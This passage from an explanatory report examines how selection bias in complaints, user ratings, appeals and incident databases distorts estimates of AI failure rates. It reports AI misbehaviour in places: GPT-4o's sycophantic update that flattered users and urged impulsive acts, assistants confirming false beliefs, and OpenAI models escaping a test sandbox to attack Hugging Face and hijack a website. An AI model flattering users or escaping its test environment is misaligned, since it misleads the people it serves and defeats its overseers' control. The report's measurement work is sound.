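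The method reweights the cases. The exact weights are unknown, but the limits on the probabilities of selection also limit the weights. To find the highest possible average, the analyst sorts the cases by outcome, gives the largest weight to those above a dividing line and the smallest weight to the rest, and tries every dividing line to see which gives the highest average. To find the lowest, the analyst swaps the two weights and tries every dividing line again.

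Suppose the users behind four complaints lost 0, 1, 2 and 9 hours of work, an average of 3 hours, and the complaints' weights can range from 1 to 4. The weighted average is highest if only the 9-hour case has a weight of 4 and the rest have a weight of 1, which gives (0 + 1 + 2 + 4 × 9)/7, or about 5.6 hours. It is lowest if the 0-hour and 1-hour cases have the weight of 4 instead, which gives 15/10, or 1.5 hours.

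When the outcome is either failure or success, the dividing line falls between the two, and letting κ vary between 1/4 and 4 gives the range. The earlier range of 0.4 to 99.6 percent came from the same method, with chances of selection that differed by a factor of up to 250.

Such a range is often too pessimistic, because its ends are reached only if every failure had the highest possible chance of selection and every success the lowest, or the reverse. In practice, users who report often and users who rarely report both meet failures and successes, so individual chances of selection can differ by a factor of 250 while κ is far smaller. The range also leaves out failures that no user can detect, because the method works only if the lower limit on the chance of selection is above zero.

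*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) narrows the range of possible population means by making assumptions about the shape of the distribution, for instance that outcomes are symmetric around their average. This could help with a severity score, but not with a yes-or-no outcome, which has no shape to constrain.

In *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2022), Tudball, Hughes and colleagues used data from UK Biobank volunteers to estimate how staying in school until 16 affected people's chance of earning more than £31,000 a year. The unweighted estimate was an increase of 18 percentage points. They then assumed that joining the study depended on sex, education, income, age and exercise, and that a typical difference in any one of these could at most double or halve the odds of joining. Under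 those assumptions, the effect could be anywhere from −134 to 94 percentage points, a range too wide to show whether staying in school raised or lowered the chance of earning that much.

The weights behind those extremes implied that about 96 percent of the country's households earned more than £31,000, when the real figure was 21 percent. Tudball and colleagues therefore kept only weights that matched four known figures: the study's response rate, the share of men, the share of households above £31,000, and the average age. This narrowed the range to between 8 and 22 points.

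The income and age figures seemed to narrow the range most. But income was the outcome under study, and the equivalent figure for an assistant would be its failure rate, which the developer is trying to find. Facts less closely connected to failure may help very little. Suppose conversations can differ by a factor of 10 in their chance of drawing a complaint, so that the assistant's failure rate lies between 9.1 and 90.9 percent. The developer also knows that users attach long documents in 10 percent of all conversations but in about 25 percent of those that draw complaints. Requiring the weights to match the 10 percent figure narrows the range only to between 9.3 and 87.0 percent.

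### Departures from ignorable selection

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, uses the overall probability that a conversation with a given set of recorded features, such as topic and length, drew a complaint. The developer can learn this probability from full logs. If selection were ignorable, failures and successes with those features would both have this probability of drawing a complaint. The model lets the odds of a complaint after a failure, or after a success, differ from the overall odds by a factor of at most Λ in either direction. Zhao and colleagues point out that setting Λ to 1 assumes ignorable selection, while an infinite Λ allows any pattern of reporting.

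For a chosen Λ, they calculate the lowest and highest weighted averages much as Aronow and Lee do. To allow for sampling error, they resample the data with replacement many times, repeat the calculation each time, and take the outer percentiles of the results.

Users complain about 1 in 500 of the assistant's conversations. With Λ = 10 and no recorded features, the probability of a complaint could be as high as 1 in 51 after a failure and as low as 1 in 4,991 after a success. Weighting each reported conversation by the inverse of its probability gives a failure rate of 1.0 percent, and swapping the two probabilities gives 99.0 percent. But the weights add up to about five million conversations, and the assistant had only one million. Requiring them to add up to one million narrows the range to between 5.1 and 94.9 percent. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile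 Balancing* (2021) offers a general modification of Zhao and colleagues' method that makes the bounds sharp.

Much recent work on sensitivity analysis centers on Tan's model, according to *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026). The model's parameter, Λ, is easy to misread beside those from other methods. For the assistant, a failure rate of 1 percent requires a κ of 99 but a Λ of about 55. Both values describe the same user behavior, but they differ because Λ compares failures with all conversations, while κ compares them with successes.

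### Risk ratios and incident data

Often the conclusion at stake is a comparison, such as whether one kind of system fails more often than another. Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, give a limit on how far selection can distort a risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. They suppose that some unrecorded factor affects both the outcome and selection, and that once this factor and the group are known, selection has no further connection with the outcome. Then

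observed ratio / true ratio ≤ B(y₁, s₁) × B(y₀, s₀), where B(y, s) = y × s / (y + s − 1)

In each group, y is the largest ratio by which the factor can change the risk, and s measures how much the frequency of any value of the factor differs between selected and unselected cases. In the first group, s is the largest ratio of a value's frequency among selected cases to its frequency among unselected cases. In the second group, s is the largest ratio in the opposite direction, unselected to selected.

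They apply this to a Brazilian study of Zika virus and microcephaly, a birth defect. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1 but missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Suppose poor access to medical care doubled the risk of microcephaly in both groups, and the two selection ratios were 1.7 and 1.5. The limit on the bias is then (2 × 1.7/2.7) × (2 × 1.5/2.5) = 1.51, so the true odds ratio is at least 73.1/1.51 = 48.4.

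If all four inputs are equal, each must be at least √R + √(R − √R) to explain away an observed ratio R. This tipping point is 16.6 for the Zika study, and epidemiologists rarely see ratios that large. At the lower end of the study's confidence interval, an odds ratio of 13.0, it is still 6.7.

Srivastava and Sah propose a related number, the E-value, for AI incident data. They want to know whether a failure is more likely to cause harm when a system is highly automated, and they recognize that incident databases favor conspicuous events. For an observed risk ratio R, the E-value is

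R + √(R × (R − 1))

The paper gives a formula for how strongly an unrecorded common cause of automation and harm would have to be associated with each of them to explain the whole ratio, but doesn't apply it to any incidents. It calls for more than 500 coded incidents, at least 75 of them involving low automation, plus data on the deployments they came from.

The E-value was designed for confounding, but selection can create a risk ratio without any confounder. Suppose highly automated and closely supervised systems each have 1,000 failures, of which 100 cause harm, so automation makes no difference. A database records 50 of the 900 harmless failures in each group and 10 of the 100 harmful failures of supervised systems. Because journalists prefer stories about machines acting alone, the database records 50 of the 100 harmful failures of automated systems. Among recorded failures, half of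 those from automated systems cause harm, compared with a sixth of those from supervised systems. The risk ratio is therefore 3, which gives an E-value of 5.4. A reader who looks for a confounder that strong will find none, and may wrongly conclude that automation causes harm.

Smith and VanderWeele find that the E-value's formula applies to selection in some cases, including when selected cases have a higher risk than unselected ones in both groups, as they do in this database. But the inputs then have a different meaning, and 5.4 is the threshold only if they are equal. Harm itself affects which failures the database records, so the "unrecorded factor" has to include harm, and y becomes infinite. The other input then needs to reach only 3. Its actual value is 9, because harm is nine times as common among the automated systems' recorded failures as among their unrecorded ones. Without a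 specific account of how incidents enter the database, an E-value can make a finding look more robust than it is.

This calculation is impossible with a database that contains only harmful incidents. Every recorded failure caused harm, so the risk ratio is 1 whatever effect automation has. Srivastava and Sah suggest measuring failures separately from harm, using data from tests before deployment or logs of near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they took effect. They note that aviation has mature systems for reporting near misses, while those for healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardized.

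### A bound for medical prediction models

A hospital's patients are also a selected group, so a model that predicts well for them may do worse elsewhere. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate an upper bound on a model's average error in a wider population. The analyst doesn't have to choose a strength of selection, but must know how some causes of selection, such as age and income, are distributed in that population, and the mean and variance of every other variable.

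The calculation first reweights the patients to match the population on the known causes of selection. It then looks for further causes by checking which variables must affect selection for the weighted sample to match the population's averages. Finally, it multiplies each patient's weight by a worst-case factor, which is how much more common patients with the same features and outcome could be at the least favorable value of those further causes.

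To test the bound, the researchers took 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large American health study, and simulated selection into a smaller dataset. They had everyone's data, so they could compare the bound with the true error. The bound held in 97 percent of tests, compared with 82 percent for the next best method, which weighted only on the known causes. In fully artificial data it held in 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for the best alternatives. The researchers counted misses within a small tolerance as successes, and they chose prediction tasks in which selection made a large difference.

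They also compared emergency patients from one Boston hospital with the All of Us participants. The bound came close to the true error for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. They could not check the bound for deaths in hospital because the wider data lacked some of the variables. In the simulations, the bound was sometimes too low when samples were small or selection was strong, because the selected data then lacked some kinds of people.

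The bound assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome once the causes of selection are known, and the search for further causes excludes the outcome itself. That may be reasonable for hospital patients, who didn't come to the hospital because a model would later make a mistake about them, so the method could help a developer who tested a medical model at one hospital. But people complain about an assistant because it failed, so the method can't correct for selection in complaints.

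### Who chooses the number?

A developer who wanted to report a low failure rate could assume a κ of 500 and announce a rate of 0.2 percent, and the complaints wouldn't contradict it. Liu, Wang and Altman similarly object that researchers choose the parameters of a sensitivity analysis in an "ad hoc" way, though their main worry is that the resulting bounds may be too loose.

Recorded failures help somewhat to narrow the range of plausible failure rates. In the earlier example, server logs showed 6,000 crashes, and users complained about 300 of them, or one in 20. If users report all failures as often as they report crashes, the 1,000 verified failures imply 20,000 in total, a failure rate of 2 percent and a κ of 49. For the rate to be 1 percent, the 700 verified failures that weren't crashes would have to come from only 4,000 such failures. Users would then be reporting them 3.5 times as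 often as crashes, which seems unlikely unless many of them were severe.

Calibrating on features such as topic is riskier, because the failure itself is probably the main reason people complain, and differences between topics don't show how strong its effect is. Even if programmers are ten times as likely as cooks to give feedback, a failure could raise the chance of feedback by more than that.

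A feature may still help when reviewers can record it only for the complaints. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) shows that the analyst then needs to vary only one unknown, the feature's distribution in the population. In the earlier example, the assistant failed 20 percent of the time for demanding users and 5 percent for everyone else. If reviewers can identify the demanding users in the feedback, the developer needs only their share of all conversations. A share between 30 and 70 percent gives an overall failure rate between 9.5 and 15.5 percent. This works because users within each group gave feedback equally often after failures and successes.

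Experts can estimate κ instead, preferably in parts. Few people have an intuition about κ itself, but support staff may be able to estimate what share of failures users notice and what share of those they report. If the answers are 20 to 60 percent and 5 to 20 percent, users report between 1 and 12 percent of all failures, and the assistant's failure rate is between 0.8 and 10 percent. This is harder for methods with many parameters. Tudball and colleagues warn that analysts who try out combinations of values by hand may overlook plausible ones that would change the result. *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias* (Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues, 2023) uses known population averages instead of an assumed strength of selection, but these averages help little unless they are informative about failure.

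The remaining option is to publish the tipping point and let readers judge it. Smith and VanderWeele suggest this when a summary is enough, and recommend a table of results across plausible values when researchers know more. A tipping point requires no guess about κ, but readers still need to know roughly which values are normal. In epidemiology, a ratio of 16.6 is extraordinary. Among complaints, a κ of 99 might not be, because people seldom complain when nothing has gone wrong. Readers can judge the figure more easily if the developer also states the reporting behavior it implies, which is that users would have to report one failure in 10 and one success in 990.

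## User ratings, complaints and appeals

Developers can't calculate κ from ratings alone, but researchers can test methods of correcting for selection. They take answers whose quality has already been recorded, hide most of the verdicts, and see which method's estimate is closest to the result from the full set.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco did this with UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from language models. GPT-4 had scored every answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of 7 or more as good. They sorted 5,000 randomly chosen prompts by topic and kept the 10,232 answers that fell into 18 clear topics. The true share of good answers was 62.5 percent.

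They then simulated users who rated some of the answers. For each topic, the program picked a random chance, between 2 and 12 percent, that a user would rate a good answer. It multiplied that chance by a random number between 1 and 10 to get the chance that a user would rate a bad one. When they rated an answer, the simulated users always gave a good one a thumbs-up and a bad one a thumbs-down. They rated about 17 percent of the answers.

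| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| raw mean of the ratings | 26% | none given |
| reweighting by topic | 38% | none given |
| reweighting by topic, Bayesian version | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| one pair of response rates for all topics | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| separate response rates for each topic, vague priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| separate response rates for each topic, informed priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

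A prior describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before anyone looks at the data. The informed model's priors put the chance that a user rates a good answer at about 7 percent and κ at about 2.5, with roughly a two-in-three chance that κ lies between 1.4 and 4.6. They contained no specific information about how good the answers were. This model's interval is the only one in the table that contains the true value.

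Thumbs-down made up 73.8 percent of the simulated users' ratings, so the odds of a bad answer were 2.82 among rated answers, compared with 0.60 among all answers. Dividing 2.82 by 0.60 gives a κ of 4.7, which measures the strength of the simulated selection. The simulated users rated about 7 percent of the good answers and 33 percent of the bad ones.

Morandi and Viswanathan also varied how strongly users reacted to bad answers. The next table shows how many percentage points each estimate missed by.

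| Largest multiplier for bad answers | Raw mean | Reweighting by topic | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

In the first row, the chance of a rating depends only on topic, and reweighting is nearly exact. The informed model does worse there than the raw mean, because its priors give bad answers a higher chance of being rated. When users do rate bad answers more often, reweighting fails and the informed model is the most accurate of the three.

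The researchers then repeated the simulation 50 times with the largest multiplier set to 10, drawing new response rates each time. The informed model's intervals were typically 40 points wide and contained the true value in all 50 runs. The Bayesian version of reweighting produced intervals that were typically 6 points wide, around an estimate that was off by 26 points, and none of them contained the true value.

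### Two counts and three unknowns

Each topic has only two useful counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. These counts depend on three unknowns: the share of good answers, the chance that a user rates a good answer, and the chance that a user rates a bad one. Suppose 1,000 conversations on one topic produce 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down.

| Share of good answers | Users rate good answers | Users rate bad answers | κ |
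|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% of the time | 10% of the time | 1 |
| 62.5% | 6.4% | 16% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| 93% | 4.3% | 86% | 20 |

Every row produces the same 100 ratings. Reweighting by topic leads to the first row because it assumes that κ is 1 within each topic. A prior centered on a κ of 2.5 gives more weight to the second row.

The simulation's accuracy therefore depends on how close the priors were to the truth, and they were close. The informed prior put the chance of rating a good answer at about 7 percent, which is also the average of the 2 to 12 percent range the program drew from. About 4.4 percent of all answers got a thumbs-up, and dividing that by 7 percent gives 62 percent, almost exactly the true share of good answers. A prior of 5 percent would have given 87 percent, and a prior of 10 percent would have given 44 percent. The sweep varied how users reacted to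 bad answers but not how often they rated good ones, so it didn't test the prior where it was most accurate.

A real developer would need a way to set the priors. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates from the product's dashboard and assuming, for this step only, that half of the answers are good. The chance that a user rates a good answer is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and κ is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. But priors centered on these values imply that half of the answers are good, whatever the two counts are.

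The paper argues that this is not circular, because the priors are wide enough to cover any product that gives good answers 30 to 70 percent of the time. A good assistant may well be outside that range. If 95 percent of its answers are good and it receives two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, κ is 38. The recipe would center the prior for κ on 2, and at the width used in the paper, 38 is nearly five standard deviations above that. The model's estimate of the assistant's quality would then be much too low.

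A model's fit to the ratings doesn't reveal a bad prior. The researchers scored each model on how well it predicted the counts for a topic left out of the fitting. The informed model and the Bayesian version of reweighting scored almost the same, although their estimates were 18 points apart. The researchers recommend comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have judged, which would expose the error.

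The simulation's conditions were also more favorable than real ones in several ways. It treated GPT-4 scores as the truth, though such scores can favor long answers. The researchers dropped the 49 percent of answers that the clustering software could not place in any topic, and a developer who did the same would learn nothing about nearly half of the product's use. Users of real products rate perhaps 0.5 to 5 percent of conversations, compared with 17 percent in the simulation, and they sometimes give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer.

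As evidence that the problem is large in practice, the paper cites a deployed system whose score rose from 34 percent to 83 percent after correction. The example comes from an earlier disclosure of the method, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), which shares an author with the paper. The two scores imply a κ of about 9.5, twice the top of the range considered typical in the informed prior. If the example is right, the default prior would have fit it poorly.

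### What a reversed decision proves

Appeals can support a firmer conclusion than ratings, though a more limited one. On large social media platforms, automated systems decide which posts to remove, and users can contest a removal. If the platform restores the post, it concedes that the system made a mistake. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all of Meta, work out what such concessions prove. The paper is theoretical and reports no results from any platform.

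Each reversed removal was an error, so reversals divided by removals gives a lower bound on the error rate, as F/N does for complaints. Suppose a platform has promised that at most 3 percent of its removals will be wrong, and it reverses 47,000 out of a million. At least 4.7 percent were wrong, so it missed its target. This is true no matter who appeals, because errors that nobody contests can only make the true rate higher.

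Some reversals are not real concessions, because a platform may restore a post out of goodwill or after the user supplies new evidence. In the example, the conclusion holds unless more than 36 percent of the reversals were of this kind, since 64 percent of 47,000 is just over 30,000. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure, which works like a tipping point for κ but concerns the platform's own records rather than its users' behavior. The platform can also check early, because the number of reversals can only grow. It would know it had missed the target once about 64 percent of them had arrived.

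User reports give a similar result for harmful posts that the system left up. Suppose the platform removed 140,000 posts only after users reported them. Even if all of the system's million removals were correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000 harmful posts, or 88 percent, so it can't have met a 95 percent target. The true share could be higher if the million leaves out harmful posts that the platform removed without a report, such as those removed by another team.

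The bound on wrong removals holds only if every reversal belongs to one of the removals in the count. Suppose 20,000 of the 47,000 reversals concerned posts that the platform had removed in earlier months. Only 27,000 would then count against this month's million, or 2.7 percent, and there would no longer be evidence that the platform missed its target. Agarwal and colleagues think a mismatch of this kind is the most likely explanation when reversals exceed the target, so the platform should look for one first. They add that a platform that can't match its reversals to its removals doesn't know which decisions its published accuracy figure covers.

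The researchers first built a different check, which used a random audit in place of the target, but they rejected it as a test of quality. An audit gives an upper limit on the number of wrong removals, and the check raised an alarm if reversals exceeded that limit. Reversals can't outnumber wrong removals, so if they exceed the limit, the limit was too low. A 97.5 percent upper limit is too low at most 2.5 percent of the time, however bad the moderation is. If wrong removals doubled and the audit measured the change correctly, the limit would rise too and the check would not raise an alarm. An alarm would therefore reveal a fault in the audit or the records, which is useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether moderation had got worse.

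A low number of reversals isn't proof of quality either. If users can appeal only 2 percent of removals, a platform will always meet a target of reversing no more than 3 percent of them. A platform could also keep the number down by refusing more appeals. Reviewers who misread a rule in the same way as the automated system will uphold its mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures for the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, when users contested about 165 million moderation decisions and platforms overturned about 30 percent of them. The act requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy, but it doesn't define accuracy or require platforms to commit to a level in advance, so there is no target to compare the reversals with. A platform may report the share of its decisions that nobody overturned, but appeals can't be used to check that figure because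 it is calculated from them.

The method could work for other automated decisions when the person harmed knows about the decision, such as when a bank blocks a payment. It is much less useful for an assistant's answers, because people don't appeal against an answer they believe.

### Failures that users do not notice

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how many AI failures leave no trace in what users write. They used language models to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to make them public in return for free access to ChatGPT. The models labeled 63 percent of the conversations as containing a failure. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79 percent of these failures and a clear sign in 12 percent, and the other 9 percent were mixed. Often the user left, accepted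 a confident wrong answer, or got a plausible answer to a question they hadn't asked.

Part of the reason is that 63 percent of the conversations had only one message from the user, so those users never reacted to the answer in writing. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50 percent. The labels may also be wrong. The two main annotating models agreed on 94 percent of cases when both worked from the same summary of warning signs, but on 86 percent when they read the conversations themselves. Even where they agreed, both could be wrong.

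The researchers had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts to see whether the pattern would last. The failure rate fell from 42 percent to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that means little because no user saw the new answers.

These figures make some values of κ harder to believe. If the assistant with 2,000 complaints had a failure rate of 1 percent, users would have reported 1,000 out of 10,000 failures. If they noticed only 12 percent of failures, they would have reported about five of every six they noticed, or about half if the mixed cases also count as noticed. Users who rate fewer than one answer in a hundred are unlikely to report such a large share, so the assistant's failure rate is probably higher than 1 percent, unless its failures are much easier to spot than those in WildChat.

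The share of failures that get noticed also depends on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a language model sorted the users in about 21,000 WildChat conversations by how skillfully they worked with the AI. The most skilled users had failures in 64 percent of their conversations, partly because they attempted harder tasks, and 59 percent of those failures were visible. The least skilled had failures in 24 percent, of which 12 percent were visible. That is about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled users and about three for the least skilled. A developer who counted only visible failures would conclude that the AI failed the most skilled users 13 times as often as the least skilled, but the ratio for all labeled failures was 2.7.

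Some of this gap comes from how the model rated skill, which depended partly on whether users questioned the answers they got. A gap in this direction is still plausible, so complaints from experts can make a product appear to perform worst for the people who check its work.

Unnoticed failures reduce κ, but it can still be well above 1. Suppose users notice 12 percent of failures and report those 100 times as often as successes, and report the rest at the same rate as successes. Then κ is 0.12 × 100 + 0.88 × 1, or about 13. κ falls below 1 only if users are less likely to complain about failures than about correct answers. This can happen when users mistakenly complain about correct answers, or when failures are more pleasant than the truth.

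### Failures that users like

A failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Training for the update had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

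Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release, and later called the decision to launch a mistake.

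OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognized the problem, so some users probably objected. The account gives no rating figures, and nobody can calculate κ from it. It shows that a favorable average can hide a failure serious enough for a company to withdraw its product.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. The researchers used a language model to pick out conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution. A larger share of the ratings for these conversations were thumbs-up than for the average conversation. The same was true of conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. If users rate such conversations as often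 as others, they give them fewer thumbs-down, and κ for this kind of failure is below 1.

The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in conversations where people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own wishes, such as by sending a message it had drafted. Many of these people expressed regret. Someone who rates an answer before following it can't take any resulting harm into account. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a better answer.

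In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality than other responses, and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

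A newer study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), also measured accuracy. It gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. After the challenges, 82 percent of its answers were correct when it was told to put accuracy first, compared with 60 percent without special instructions and 9 percent when it was told to agree with the user. In a separate task, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the version without special instructions, and also found it less respectful.

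The participants never rated the factual answers, and the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its accuracy, so this result doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. The versions told to flatter scored no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people recognize strong flattery, and that some of their ratings were highest for moderately supportive responses and fell when responses became openly sycophantic. Ratings may therefore catch crude flattery but miss milder flattery.

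The upper bound assumes that users report failures at least as readily as successes, so it is wrong when κ is below 1. If half of the complaints prove to be real failures and κ is 0.5, the failure rate is 67 percent, while the bound would put it at 50 percent or less. A complaint file that covers every kind of failure may have a κ well above 1 because crashes and obvious errors dominate it. The bound can then hold for failures overall but be badly wrong for flattery.

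Wrong answers that please users can also make a worse system look better in complaint counts. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 obvious failures a month and users report one in 10, which gives 1,000 verified complaints. An update halves the obvious failures but adds 20,000 pleasing wrong answers, of which users report one in 1,000. Verified complaints fall to 520, while failures rise to 25,000. Training on user ratings makes this more likely, because it discourages failures users dislike and can reward those they enjoy.

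User feedback can also make a failure seem to be growing more common when it isn't. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations that were potentially harmful grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the conversations had changed or only the people who rated them. One possibility they raise is that better models give users fewer basic errors to complain about. If a month's feedback contains 900 basic errors and 100 cases of flattery, and a new model halves the basic errors, flattery's share rises from 10 to about 18 percent even though the number of cases hasn't changed.

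## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

Companies rarely publish their users' ratings and complaints, so outsiders who want to know how often AI systems fail turn to public databases of AI incidents. Volunteers and software compile most of these databases from news reports. Some governments have also begun to require developers to report serious incidents. Like the number of complaints, the number of entries depends on exposure, the failure rate and the reporting probability.

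### How an incident becomes public

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, detected an intruder that carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face stopped the attack without outside help and announced it on July 16. Days later OpenAI publicly linked the attack to models whose hacking ability it had been testing.

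A company with weaker security might not have noticed the intruder. If OpenAI had not traced the attack to its own tests, or had not disclosed the link, the public record would show a hack by an unknown attacker.

Some harms go undetected because nobody can see them in a single case. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which reportedly showed content about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any one viewer was directly harmed, but the combined effect on society may be serious.

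Other harms go unrecorded because no one can show that they would not have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs may be incomplete or destroyed, so that even the developer can't tell whether the system was responsible. They expect a mandatory reporting system to have such gaps too.

Whether an incident becomes public depends on the motives of those who could disclose it. Mengesha and colleagues mention incidents related to terrorism, which governments suppress for national security reasons. AI developers also differ in what they disclose. At the time of KQED's article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed escapes from a test environment. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site,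 described a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. A count of public incidents in mid-July would have missed both incidents.

Differences at each step multiply. If a dramatic failure has an 80 percent chance of passing each of these three steps and a slow, diffuse one has a 20 percent chance, the dramatic failure is 64 times as likely to become public.

### What database editors say about their own data

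American law requires airlines and other operators to report aviation accidents, but no such rule covers most AI systems. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore says readers should treat its entries as representative of "public incidents", not of all known incidents. A research assistant assembled the early entries from links that two other people had collected. He used those links to choose Google search terms, then opened the promising results on the first three pages. He left out hypothetical and academic cases, and those that had caused no real harm.

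*The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) described two further biases. The database was only in English, and most people who submitted incidents lived in the English-speaking world. Many of the early reports came from people at member organizations of the Partnership on AI, the nonprofit behind the database. McGregor called this a major reason why Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies with the most incidents, although more than half of the entries involved much smaller developers. A ranking of companies by number of entries would partly reflect how closely contributors watched each company.

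A small group still makes most of the submissions to the database. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had made 84 percent of the 5,866 submissions received. Mengesha and colleagues report that most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some use alerts and systematic searches.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database that uses language models to sort news stories. It held 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database held 1,460. Part of the difference comes from how the two databases count incidents. The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so it may count an article published a week after the first report as a second incident. It also counts general stories about a type of harm that don't describe a specific event.

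The choice of database can therefore determine what a study finds. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The most common harms in these public reports concerned children's dignity, their mental health and how others depicted them. The researchers list reporting bias among the main threats to their results.

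Incident databases also include harms that user feedback would miss. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so they could not have given it a bad rating, and the students who used it had no reason to, because it did what they wanted.

Even with complete information, editors would have to decide what counts as one incident. A Dutch government algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against many families, and some of their children went into foster care. Editors could count that as one incident or as one for each family. Paeth and colleagues note that a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of people even if it rarely makes things up. A database may record those errors as one entry or not at all.

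### Who publishes determines what the records show

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, cataloged failures and security flaws of AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. They searched 17 types of source and found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged duplicates. For each record, they noted how the problem became public and whether anyone had suffered a real consequence.

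| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| an agent failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| someone reported a security flaw responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 184 of the 487 records, or 38 percent, involved real harm. If researchers had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations with the same results, the share would have fallen to 24 percent, even though agents would have behaved no differently.

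Comparisons between types of agent have the same problem. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, real harm occurred in 8 percent of the 83 involving assistants and 54 percent of the 59 involving fully autonomous agents. Most of the apparent effect of autonomy comes from how the cases became public. Observed attacks and failures without an attacker made up 33 of the autonomous agent records but only seven of the assistant records. Within those two categories, harm occurred in 30 of the 33 autonomous cases and six of the seven assistant cases.

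Kumar and colleagues state that none of their counts can be used to estimate how often agents fail, how risky a vendor is, or how well a safeguard works. They don't know how many agents people run, and successful safeguards seldom make the news. Companies that disclose their flaws look worse than those that don't. One independent security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and removing them raises the share of records involving real harm from 24 to 31 percent. Records that appear in more than one source can't be used to estimate how many incidents are missing, because the sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random.

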